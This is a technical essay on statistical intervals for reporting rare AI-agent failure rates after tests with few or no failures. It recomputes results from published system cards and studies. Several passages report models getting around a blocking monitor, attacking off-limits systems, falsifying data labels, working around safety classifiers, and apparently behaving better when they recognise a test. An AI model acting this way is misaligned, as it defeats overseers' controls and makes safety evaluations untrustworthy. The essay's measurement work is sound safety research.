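The central interval requires more clean runs to pass, about 3.69 divided by the limit, compared with 3.00 divided by the limit for the shortest interval. For a limit of one in 300, the exact numbers are 1,104 and 897, a difference of 23%. The extra runs halve the chance that an agent with a failure rate exactly at the limit passes, from 5% to 2.5%. They also reduce the chance that a good agent passes, from 64% to 58% for one with a true failure rate of 0.05%.

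Another drawback of using the shortest interval as a pass mark is that its tolerance shrinks as failures accumulate, from 5.0% after none to 3.7% after ten. The central interval's tolerance is always 2.5%. An evaluator who uses the shortest interval therefore applies a slightly stricter standard to agents that failed more often in longer tests, probably without meaning to.

### One-sided upper bounds and the rule of three

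An evaluator who wants to report a single number can instead choose a probability, such as 5%, and find the rate that the failure rate has that probability of exceeding. For 5%, that rate is the 95% upper bound. The corresponding range starts at 0 because all of the excluded probability is above the bound.

After a clean test, the best-known upper bound is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in medicine in 1983. Their version is a confidence bound and needs no prior. It looks for the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

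(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

For small θ, the left side is close to e^(−nθ), so nθ is about −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and θ is about 3/n. As Winkler and colleagues note, a uniform prior leads to 3/(n + 1), which is practically the same. For other levels, the limit is −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. This gives 2.3/n at 90% and 4.6/n at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note for medical researchers, recommends a general formula like this because the level may matter when planning a small early trial.

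After zero failures, the 95% upper bound equals the top of the shortest 95% interval, because both leave 5% of the probability above them. After one or more failures, the shortest interval also leaves out a little probability at the bottom, so less than 5% lies above it and it ends higher than the bound. The table gives all three limits as expected numbers of failures, using the Poisson approximation with a uniform prior. Dividing them by the number of runs gives failure rates.

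| Failures | 95% upper bound | Top of the shortest 95% interval | Top of the central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.77 | 5.57 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.95 | 8.77 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 17.61 | 18.39 |

The 95% upper bound is the top of the central 90% interval, however many failures occur. The top of the shortest 95% interval equals this bound if no failures occur. Otherwise it is slightly higher, so an evaluator who calls it a "95% upper bound" is being slightly too cautious.

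Authors sometimes confuse one-sided and two-sided limits. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a study of hospital patients, describes 3/n as the upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval. The usual two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for each end, has an upper limit of 3.69/n. The study's figure is a good one-sided 95% bound, but because it is mislabelled, a reader who compared it with a correctly labelled two-sided interval would think the device safer than it is.

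### When understating the risk costs more

The scores in the previous section treated a miss as equally bad in either direction. A safety evaluator can charge different amounts instead. Let a be the penalty per unit of distance when the true rate is below the interval, and b the penalty per unit when it is above. The loss is then

(U − L) + a × (distance below L) + b × (distance above U)

The best upper end has P(θ > U) = 1/b, and the best lower end has P(θ < L) = 1/a. The reasoning is the same as for Winkler's score, where the penalties a and b are both 40.

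Suppose that understating the risk is four times as bad as overstating it, so b = 4a. For the interval to hold 95%, 1/a and 1/b must add up to 5%, which gives a = 25 and b = 100. The best interval then leaves out 4% below and 1% above. After zero failures it runs from 0.041/n to 4.61/n, or from 0.004% to 0.459% for 1,000 runs. The upper end is above the one-in-300 limit, so the agent would fail. It would need about 1,380 clean runs to pass.

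The lower end is higher than the central interval's only because the interval's total probability is fixed at 95%. If the evaluator kept the low-side penalty at 40 and raised the high-side penalty to 160, the interval would leave out 2.5% of the probability below and 0.6% above, so it would hold 96.9% and end at 5.08/n.

The same formula gives the shortest interval after a clean test only if a is infinite and b is 20, because that interval leaves out nothing below and 5% above. It therefore suits someone who cares infinitely more about overstating the risk than about understating it, which is the reverse of what most safety readers want. People choose the shortest interval for other reasons, such as density or width, but it is hard to defend to a reader who cares mainly about undetected danger.

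The calculation is simpler for a single upper bound, which has no lower end. If the loss is 1 per unit for overstating the rate and c per unit for understating it, the best bound is the one that the rate has probability 1/(1 + c) of exceeding. A 95% bound is therefore right for someone who thinks understating is 19 times as bad as overstating, and a 99% bound for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. Few evaluators could defend an exact ratio, but they can check whether the ratio of 19 implied by the customary 95% is anywhere near their own view.

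### Choosing the summary after seeing the result

An evaluator might plan to report an upper bound if the agent never fails and a two-sided interval if it does. Feldman and Cousins (1998) showed in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* that choosing the type of interval based on the data, which they called "flip-flopping", can make intervals miss the true value more often than their confidence level allows.

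Their example is a physicist measuring a quantity that cannot be negative, such as a mass, with a standard error of 1. If the measurement is below 3, the physicist reports a 90% upper limit, which is the measurement plus 1.28. If it is above 3, the physicist reports a central 90% interval, which is the measurement plus or minus 1.64. Each procedure is valid on its own. But suppose the true value is 2. The measurement is below 0.72 in 10% of experiments, and the upper limit is then less than 2. In another 5%, the measurement is above 3.64, and the central interval starts above 2. The combined procedure therefore misses the true value 15% of the time instead of 10%, and the same is true for all true values between 1.36 and 4.28.

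The same thing can happen with counts of failures. Suppose an evaluator reports 0 to 3.00/n after a clean test and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval otherwise. If the evaluator always used Clopper–Pearson, the intervals would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. With the switch, the interval reported after a clean test excludes a true rate just above 3.00/n. Coverage there drops slightly, to 93.8%, the same as for the shortest interval, so the evaluator can no longer promise 95%.

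The switch does less damage to credible intervals, because whichever summary the evaluator chooses still has a 95% posterior probability given the observed count. The greater danger is that someone looks at several summaries and reports the one that passes, which would be the shortest interval in the example with 1,000 clean runs.

Feldman and Cousins solved the problem for confidence intervals by replacing the two procedures with one. For each possible expected number of failures λ, the method draws up a list of counts that would be unsurprising. It ranks the counts by the ratio

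R = P(k | λ) / P(k | best λ)

where "best λ" is the value that makes the count k most probable. Without false alarms, this is k itself. Counts go on the list in order of R until their total probability reaches 95%. The interval after a test then consists of every λ whose list includes the observed count.

After a test with no failures, the upper limit is the largest λ that keeps zero on the list. At λ = 3.0, the counts from one to eight all rank above zero, but their total probability is only 94.6%, so the list must also include zero to reach 95%. At λ = 3.1, the same eight counts reach just over 95% without it. Zero drops off the list at λ = 3.09, so the interval after zero failures is 0 to 3.09. After one failure it is 0.05 to 5.14, and after three it is 0.82 to 8.25. The method therefore moves from an upper limit to a two-sided interval without any decision by the evaluator. *Detection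 of VHE Gamma Radiation from the Pulsar Wind Nebula MSH 15-52* (2009), a gamma-ray astronomy work, explains that this matters most for weak signals, where researchers cannot know in advance whether they will need a limit or a two-sided interval.

The drawback is a looser limit. In the physicist's example, the 90% upper limit for a measurement of 0 rises from 1.28 to 1.64. For a clean test of an agent, the difference is small, since 3.09/n is only 3% above the rule of three's 3/n. With 1,000 clean runs, the interval ends at 0.309%, which is below one in 300, so the agent passes.

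When some recorded events are false alarms, the Feldman–Cousins method has the odd property that a worse grader can produce a more reassuring limit. Suppose a grader wrongly flags three harmless runs per thousand on average, but flags none in a test of n = 1,000 runs. The Feldman–Cousins 95% upper limit is then 1.63/n, compared with 3.09/n for a perfect grader that also flags none. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian upper bound is 3.00/n in both cases, because a test with no flags had no false alarms, however many the evaluator expected. Feldman and Cousins acknowledge the complaint but think it comes from reading confidence intervals as statements of probability about the true value. They suggest also reporting the average limit expected from such a test if there were no real events, which is 5.36/n for this grader.

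Feldman and Cousins prefer confidence intervals for publishing the result of an experiment, but they do not claim that their intervals are the right tool for decisions. For decisions, they think scientists should use Bayesian reasoning with a prior that reflects the scientists' actual beliefs, and they consider uniform priors hard to justify. On that view, an evaluator could publish a Feldman–Cousins interval, while the company deciding whether to release the agent would use an exceedance probability.

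Evaluators can also let the results determine when they stop testing. Kazin simulated repeated tests of a fair coin, stopping as soon as the shortest 95% interval was entirely inside or entirely outside 45% to 55%. This rule wrongly declared the coin unfair about 6% of the time. When Kazin also required the interval to be no wider than 8 percentage points before stopping, the false verdicts disappeared.

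Continuing to test after a failure until the upper bound falls below the limit makes a bad agent more likely to pass. With a 95% upper bound and a limit of one in 300, an agent passes if it has no failures in about 900 runs, one failure in 1,420 runs, two in 1,890 or three in 2,330. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points, and a 10.8% chance if the evaluator checks at all four and stops at the first pass. The posterior after a given number of failures and runs doesn't depend on why testing stopped, so a Bayesian would report the same probability that the rate exceeds the limit either way. But a regulator who wants to keep the share of bad agents that pass at 5% still has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a stricter bound.

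A similar problem arises with several types of failure. Colombi and colleagues consider an upper bound that must hold for every type that did not occur. With M possible types, ln(M/α)/n is enough. For ten types at the 95% level this is 5.30/n, compared with 3.00/n for one type. Colombi and colleagues warn against replacing ten with six in the formula when only six of the ten types did not occur. The resulting bound of 4.79/n loses coverage because the data determined which types the evaluator counted.

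### What medicine and nuclear safety report

Medical writers promote the rule of three mainly to stop people from treating zero events as proof of safety. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was addressed to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It calls 3/n the "maximum risk" and recommends it for more than 30 patients. "Maximum" is too strong, since the true risk can be higher than a 95% bound, but the advice is sound, because a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication still cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%.

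*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of many trials, also recommends 3/n when no patient had the adverse effect. It raises two further questions that no formula can answer: how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect and how long they followed the patients. For an AI agent, the first question is how reliably the grader detects failures. If the grader catches only half of all leaks, zero recorded leaks in 1,000 runs support an upper bound of about 0.6%, not 0.3%.

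Researchers also use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers would have been 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases from other causes, so an upper bound alone would have shown little about the drug. They therefore added a comparison group of similar size.

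The rule can give strange results when people treat the bound as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use it to assign a frequency to side effects that did not appear in the trials but that doctors reported later. Suppose a side effect affects one patient in 100,000, and none of the 3,000 patients in the trials had it. The rule then gives a frequency of one in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high. The review acknowledges this paradox. The bound is correct because the true frequency is below it, but it is a poor estimate of that frequency.

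Nuclear engineers need more than a bound, because they combine the failure rates of many pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the risk of an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003) therefore treats each rate as a distribution that analysts can carry through the calculation. It typically summarises that distribution with a central 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The top of this interval is also a 95% upper bound, so the interval serves both readers who want a range and readers who only want a bound. With the Jeffreys prior, which the handbook often uses when there is little other information, the interval after zero failures is 0.002/n to 1.92/n.

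Some engineers favour non-central intervals. In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, a paper on the website of Canada's nuclear regulator, Breitung and Maes compare the most common methods and prefer a Bayesian estimate with a non-central interval. They begin with a public dispute about gas pipeline joints. One side called the joints' safety "absolute" because no one had ever reported a failure, and the other argued that the risk was very small but could not be zero.

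### What a bare upper bound hides

An upper bound doesn't show whether the agent ever failed. Zero failures in 1,000 runs and three failures in about 2,590 runs both give a 95% upper bound of 0.30%, but the second agent has leaked data, while the first may hardly ever do so. The probability that the failure rate is above 0.05% is 96% for the second agent and 61% for the first. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle medical records would want to know about this difference and read the transcripts of the three leaks. Reporting the failure count next to the bound solves the problem.

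Another problem with upper bounds is that combining several makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the rule of three and its alternatives, raises this objection. Suppose we check 1,000 runs for ten independent types of failure and find none. Adding the ten 95% upper bounds gives 3.0% for the total rate. With a uniform prior on each type, the 95% upper bound calculated directly for the total is only 1.6%.

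A cautious bound on an error rate can make the final answer less cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders in newborns. After about 13,000 correct negative results, a co-author's daughter was the first baby to test positive. The doctors needed the probability that she had the disorder, which depends on the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for that rate. With this bound, a prevalence of one in 250,000 and a sensitivity of 99.9%, Bayes' theorem gives a 1.7% probability that the baby was ill (the paper prints 1.8%). With the posterior mean false-positive rate of one in 14,000, based on a prior that medical experts helped to set, the probability is 5.3%. Using the upper bound therefore makes the positive result easier to dismiss.

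An exceedance probability avoids some of these problems, but it requires a limit, and often nobody has agreed on one. A limit of one leak in 300 tasks might be tolerable for an agent that does ten tasks a week under supervision. For one that does a million a day, it would allow more than 3,000 leaks daily. An evaluator who doesn't know how people will use the agent can report the exceedance probability for several limits and let readers find their own. For 1,000 runs with a uniform prior, the results are:

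| Failures | Above 0.1% | Above 0.2% | Above 0.333% | Above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 13% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 74% | 41% | 15% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% | 57% | 26% |

The exceedance probability also shows how close a case is. After one failure or three, both 95% intervals extend beyond 0.333%, so the agent fails the limit either way. But the exceedance probability is 15% after one failure, which leaves the question fairly open, and 57% after three, which makes the agent more likely than not to be over the limit.

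The prior is a harder problem, because the exceedance probability depends on it whether the evaluator reports a central or a shortest interval. For 1,000 clean runs and a limit of one in 300, that probability is 3.5% with the uniform prior, 1.0% with the Jeffreys prior and 15% with the Beta(2, 10) prior from earlier sections. With the Jeffreys prior, the central interval ends at 0.251% and the shortest at 0.192%, so the agent passes by both.

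Winkler and colleagues show how much real prior knowledge can lower the bound. In their contrast-agent example, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors expect the same average rate from the new agent and are 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%, the bound after the 167 patients is 0.11%, about one-sixteenth as high. Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should use such knowledge openly and report the whole posterior, instead of choosing a vague prior and a high bound to seem careful. This advice works less well when the developer supplies the prior knowledge and also wants the AI agent to pass.

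## What published AI evaluations report and how it reads

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards at release. Recent cards from xAI and OpenAI show several near-zero failure rates as percentages without a central or shortest interval. Research papers on rare failures usually give a range, but most use confidence intervals. The clearest use of shortest intervals comes from a government institute.

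### What system cards print after zero failures

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists an answer rate of 0.00 for harmful requests, and the same rate when the user adds a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. On AgentDojo, a test of whether planted text can hijack an agent, the attack success rate is also 0.00. The table has no column for counts or ranges. With two decimals, 0.00 covers any share below 0.5%, so in a test of 1,000 runs it could mean no failures or four. With a uniform prior, the central 95% interval ends at 0.37% after no failures and at 1.02% after four. Rounding can therefore hide a much larger difference than the one between the two interval types.

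OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less consistent. A table of refusal rates against a fixed set of jailbreaks gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, but the text introducing it doesn't say which method produced them. A table of harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces has no intervals. It lists GPT-6 Astra's rates of destructive actions, service disruption, weakened security and circumvented restrictions as 0.0% each. When the testers also gave the model a policy on when to ask users for confirmation, the rate of service disruption was 0.3%.

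A reader could conclude that the policy made disruption more common. The table has no run counts, but if the 0.0% came from 500 runs, the shortest 95% interval would be 0% to 0.60% and the central one 0.005% to 0.73%. Both contain 0.3%, so either would have shown the reader that the policy may have made no difference.

OpenAI reports some other results in prose. Auto-review is a second model that can block a coding agent's commands. After a block, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra made no attempts. In another test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that was off limits. Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization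 boundary" in the real world. That warning concerns other tasks and settings, whereas an interval would address how often Astra would fail if OpenAI repeated the same test many more times.

Readers can also mistake a low percentage for a statistical bound. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". This is most naturally read as a rounded share of the completions Anthropic monitored. As a description of past use, it needs no interval for sampling error, though the monitor may have missed some cases. A claim that the underlying failure rate is below 0.01% would need an interval. With a uniform prior, the upper end of the shortest 95% interval would fall below 0.01% after about 30,000 runs without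 a failure, and that of the central interval after about 36,900.

### Recomputing results from the Astra card

OpenAI's card also gives counts for some results, so readers can compute intervals. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified nothing in 20,000 control runs, in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

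The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Astra would attack outside targets during simulated hacking exercises. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff and used an AI monitor to rate Astra's misbehaviour from 0 to 4, which flagged 34 cases at severity 3 and none at severity 4.

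The table shows both 95% intervals for these results, assuming a uniform prior and independent runs:

| Result | Shortest interval | Central interval |
|---|---|---|
| False labels, control: 0 of 20,000 | 0% to 0.0150% | 0.0001% to 0.0184% |
| Severity 4 flags: 0 of 54,218 | 0% to 0.0055% | 0.00005% to 0.0068% |
| Attacks on outside targets: 2 of 500 | 0.06% to 1.27% | 0.12% to 1.43% |
| False labels, baseline: 17 of 10,000 | 0.101% to 0.265% | 0.107% to 0.272% |
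| Severity 3 flags: 34 of 54,218 | 0.044% to 0.086% | 0.045% to 0.088% |

The gap between the upper ends shrinks from 23% after no failures to 3% after 17. None of the card's main comparisons depends on the choice of interval. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 severity 3 flags on the same tasks, which gives a central interval of 0.107% to 0.169%, well above both of Astra's intervals.

Astra's awareness of tests is a more serious problem for these numbers. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. If Astra behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate in real use could be far above the upper limit of either interval.

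### A million draws without a failure

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, study failures on school maths problems that language models almost always solve. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers vary the names and numbers in problem templates to create about 100,000 versions of each template. A model answers each version several times, and its most common answer counts as its final one.

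Some models had no failures on some templates in a million draws. For these, Kim and colleagues report exact binomial bounds of "(0, 5.30e-06)", or 0 to 5.30 failures per million. They use a 99% level for all their intervals and name Clopper–Pearson as their exact method. After zero failures in n runs, the upper end of the two-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson interval is

1 − 0.005^(1/n)

For a million runs this is 5.298 per million, which confirms that the printed range is a two-sided 99% interval. The alternatives with a uniform prior are:

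- shortest 99% interval: 0 to 4.61 per million
- central 99% interval: 0.005 to 5.30 per million

A one-sided 99% upper bound would also be 4.61 per million. All of these limits are well below the five-nines target of 10 per million, so the choice between them affects only how many draws are needed to reach the verdict. The shortest interval would end below the target after about 461,000 clean draws, and the central interval after about 530,000.

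However, to save computation, Kim and colleagues drew the million samples from a limited number of stored answers to each question, so the draws are not a million fresh tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, had no failures on a template where a vote among 16 answers decides each result. The researchers had stored only 16 answers per question from this model, enough for one fresh vote on each of about 100,000 questions. Sampling these answers again cannot reveal a kind of error that none of them contains, so a cautious reader could use 100,000 as the number of runs. The upper end is then 53 per million, which is ten times the printed limit and above the five-nines target.

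For models that do fail, the researchers use a more efficient method, based on their finding that errors cluster on particular inputs. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The method identifies the inputs that cause failures, tests those more often, and gives each failure a lower weight to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to get an interval of the same width.

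Many of the resulting estimates have a standard error of about 1% of the failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 10,000 observed failures to reach that precision. With that many failures, the central and shortest intervals are practically identical, so efficient sampling can make the choice between them irrelevant.

### A lower limit from an actual failure

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The method uses the model's own probabilities and can give a lower limit above zero even if ordinary sampling finds no failures.

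Nazeri and colleagues first consider ordinary sampling with a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at a lower randomness setting, so the lower end of the interval was zero. At a higher setting it gave four, and the interval jumped with each one. Any interval based on a count of rare failures has these jumps, though Nazeri and colleagues consider them a shortcoming. For example, the first failure raises the upper end of the 99% interval from 5.30/n to 7.43/n.

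After a test with no failures, they call the upper end of the interval a one-sided bound but still allow only half of the 1% error above it. Their limit is therefore 5.30/n instead of 4.61/n. This is the right choice for anyone who would report a two-sided interval after a failure, because it avoids choosing the type of interval after seeing the result.

The paper's own method uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete answer gives the exact probability of that answer. If a search finds a harmful answer with a probability of one in ten million, the failure rate on that prompt must be at least one in ten million. Each further harmful answer adds its probability to this lower limit. The search follows patterns in the model's internal activity that tend to accompany harmful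 answers. If it misses some harmful answers, the limit is lower but still valid, provided that the grader is right about which answers are harmful.

This lower limit is evidence that the model can fail, unlike the lower end of a central interval after a test with no failures. But the search cannot provide an upper limit, because it may have missed many harmful answers.

### Estimating rates near one in 100,000

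In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write that "zero is not a rate". Their running example is a model that writes code to compare two secret tokens, such as passwords. A careless comparison can leak information through the time it takes. The researchers trained the model to avoid this, but 2,000 runs typically showed no failures either before or after the training. Both versions would then have the same shortest 95% interval, 0% to 0.15%, and the same central one, 0.001% to 0.18%, so neither interval could show whether the training had helped.

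Their solution is to make failures more common in a controlled way. At each step of an answer, they compare the next-token probabilities of the original model, p₀, and the trained model, p₁. They then create a new model with

log p = log p₀ + α(log p₀ − log p₁) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Positive values reverse the effect of the training and exaggerate the difference. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The probabilities of those 124 answers show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, and the researchers extend that trend in a straight line back to the original and trained models.

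They tested 41 such estimates against direct counts from much larger samples, and 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. In one comparison, the direct count found five failures and a rate of 0.01%, which implies about 50,000 runs. With a uniform prior, the shortest 95% interval is 0.0035% to 0.0217% and the central one is 0.0044% to 0.0233%, so the upper ends differ by 7%. The least accurate estimate was off by far more than that, at about an eighth of the directly measured rate.

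The usual 95% interval can also fail to reflect such errors. The researchers calculated a second estimate from the same amplified runs by reweighting the failures they had seen. For one coding task, this estimate was 1.3% of the direct rate, and its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of that rate. The true rate was therefore probably at least about 50 times the top of the interval. The amplified model had produced none of the failing programs that appeared in the direct test, so the interval reflected only the variation among other failures. Another type of 95% interval calculated from those failures would have had the same problem.

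### HiBayES and Bayesian results

UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a statistical framework, uses shortest intervals. Its charts show posterior means with 95% highest posterior density intervals. HiBayES fits hierarchical models, which estimate success rates for individual tasks, subject areas and whole benchmarks together, so the estimate for a task with few runs can draw on results from similar tasks. UK AISI tried this on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, where models solved some tasks every time and never solved others.

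A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so agent evaluations are often small. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, in *HiBayES*, recommend the framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In tests of this size, the choice of interval makes a large absolute difference. For a single failure rate with a uniform prior, 20 runs without a failure give these 95% intervals:

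- shortest, computed on the failure rate: 0% to 13.3%
- central: 0.12% to 16.1%
- shortest, computed on the log-odds: 0.20% to 19.9%

A hierarchical model would give different numbers but raise the same question of scale. UK AISI's announcement does not specify the scale. One chart places the posterior means next to ordinary averages, which suggests that the axis shows success rates. But regression models for pass-or-fail data usually work in log-odds, so UK AISI may have computed the intervals on that scale. The captions also describe the thin lines as "width" and the thick lines as "uncertainty", without stating which is the 95% interval.

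Other Bayesian evaluations report probabilities instead of intervals. Kher and colleagues calculate the posterior probability that each prompt in a benchmark has a success rate above a chosen threshold. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of prompts above the threshold, and a further calculation gives the full distribution of that number.

This answers a practical question, but the result depends strongly on the prior. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts 20 times out of 20. With a separate uniform prior for every prompt, the probability that its refusal rate is above 95% is

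1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%

The expected number of prompts above the threshold is then only 66 out of 100, even though the model refused all 2,000 times. The number is low because the calculation for each prompt leaves out the results from the other 99. A hierarchical model could include them and would probably give a higher number.

Kher and colleagues also use these probabilities to choose, at each step, the prompt that should reduce the uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer runs than spreading runs evenly across prompts. It helped little on a set of harmful prompts because the model responded to nearly all of them the same way.

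### Ranges that come with the software

Many evaluators report whatever interval their software produces. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) provides a scoring tool that checks whether models correctly format documents containing code blocks and returns 95% Wilson intervals. In some groups of 180 prompts, every document had a formatting error, and the reported interval for the failure rate was 97.9% to 100%. This is the reverse of a test with no failures. With a uniform prior, the shortest interval would be 98.4% to 100%, and the central interval would be 98.0% to 99.99%, which excludes the observed rate of 100%.

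A software update can also change a default without the evaluator noticing. The announcement of version 1.0 of ArviZ, a Python library for summarising Bayesian results, does not mention the default interval type, so users should check the setting before comparing old and new results. If an update switched from shortest to central intervals, the same code would print a higher upper end after a clean test, even if the agent had not changed.

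### How a zero reads

The zero in OpenAI's hacking test shows how a result can lose its context. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while Astra did so in none. The day after the system card appeared, The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that Astra "did not attempt to go beyond its authorised scope in testing".

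That phrase does not cover all of the tests, though it seems to when read on its own. The system card also includes UK AISI's simulations, in which Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs under one set of instructions. Five days after the news story, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the test's limitations and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

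An interval would have prevented only part of this misunderstanding. "No attacks in 1,000 runs, with a 95% interval of 0% to 0.30%" would show that the true rate may not be zero. But readers would still not know that the test covered only one type of off-limits system unless the description of the test stayed with the number.

One news story cannot show how readers generally interpret such results, and none of the evaluations above tested the central and shortest intervals on readers. The shortest interval, 0% to 0.30%, may look too reassuring, and the central interval, 0.003% to 0.37%, may suggest that the evaluators saw a failure.

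Researchers could measure these effects by showing different groups of readers the result of the same 1,000-run test without failures, reported as one of the two ranges or as only an upper bound. They could ask each group whether the agent failed during the test, whether its true failure rate could be below 0.002%, and how likely that rate is to be above 0.35%. With a uniform prior, the correct answers are no, yes and about 3%. Comparing the groups' answers would show which format misleads readers least, and repeating the experiment with the failure count included would show whether adding it removes the difference.

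## Other choices that move the reported range

After a test with no failures, switching from the shortest to the central interval raises the upper end by 23%. The table compares this increase with the effects of other changes to the analysis of the same 1,000 runs without failures. The starting point is the shortest 95% interval, assuming a uniform prior, independent runs and a grader that makes no mistakes.

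| Change | Upper end | Compared with the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | |
| Central interval | 0.37% | 23% higher |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.19% | 36% lower |
| Grader catches 80% of failures | 0.37% | 25% higher |
| Grader catches 48% of failures | 0.62% | 109% higher |
| 50 prompts run 20 times each, correlation 0.05 | 0.43% | 44% higher |
| 50 prompts run 20 times each, correlation 0.74 | 2.9% | almost ten times as high |

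### The prior

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), assigns a 2% probability to a failure rate below 0.1%, compared with 0.1% for the uniform prior. After n runs with no failures, switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior lowers the upper end of the shortest interval from 3.00/n to 1.92/n, and that of the central interval from 3.69/n to 2.51/n.

The prior matters this much because a test with no failures barely distinguishes one low failure rate from another. An agent with a failure rate of 0.01% has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, and one with a rate of 0.001% has a 99% chance. The test rules out high rates, but the prior largely determines how the posterior distributes probability among the low ones.

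The choice of prior matters less as the number of failures grows. The beta posterior's first parameter is the number of failures plus 1 under the uniform prior, or plus ½ under the Jeffreys prior. With no failures, it is therefore twice as large under the uniform prior (1 versus ½), but with ten failures it is nearly the same (11 versus 10.5). Switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior lowers the central interval's upper end by 32% after no failures, 16% after one, 9% after three and 4% after ten.

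Hofer and Held describe both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior as non-informative, so an evaluator who reports using "a non-informative prior" has not said which one they used, and the two give quite different ranges. The central interval with the Jeffreys prior even ends at a lower rate than the shortest interval with the uniform prior.

The prior can also affect results reported without an interval. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replace the observed rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1) so they can compute ratios of rates when a count is zero. This is the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior. For 1,000 clean runs it is 0.05%, half the posterior mean under the uniform prior.

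### Repeated runs of the same prompts

The running example used 1,000 different tasks. Suppose the evaluators instead wrote 50 prompts and ran each one 20 times. If some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a leak, the evaluators learn less about the agent's general failure rate from running one prompt 20 times than from running 20 different prompts once each.

The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. With m runs per prompt, the standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect:

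1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 513 independent ones. Using 513 in the formula for a test with no failures nearly doubles the upper end of the range, from 0.30% to 0.58%.

This substitution overstates the problem, because the design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an average, while the upper end after a clean test depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur calls the substitution a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt's failure rate is a random draw from a beta distribution. Under this model, with a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 clean runs count as about 696 independent ones, and the shortest interval ends at 0.43%. Other patterns of failure with the same correlation give the equivalent of roughly 620 to 950 independent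 runs.

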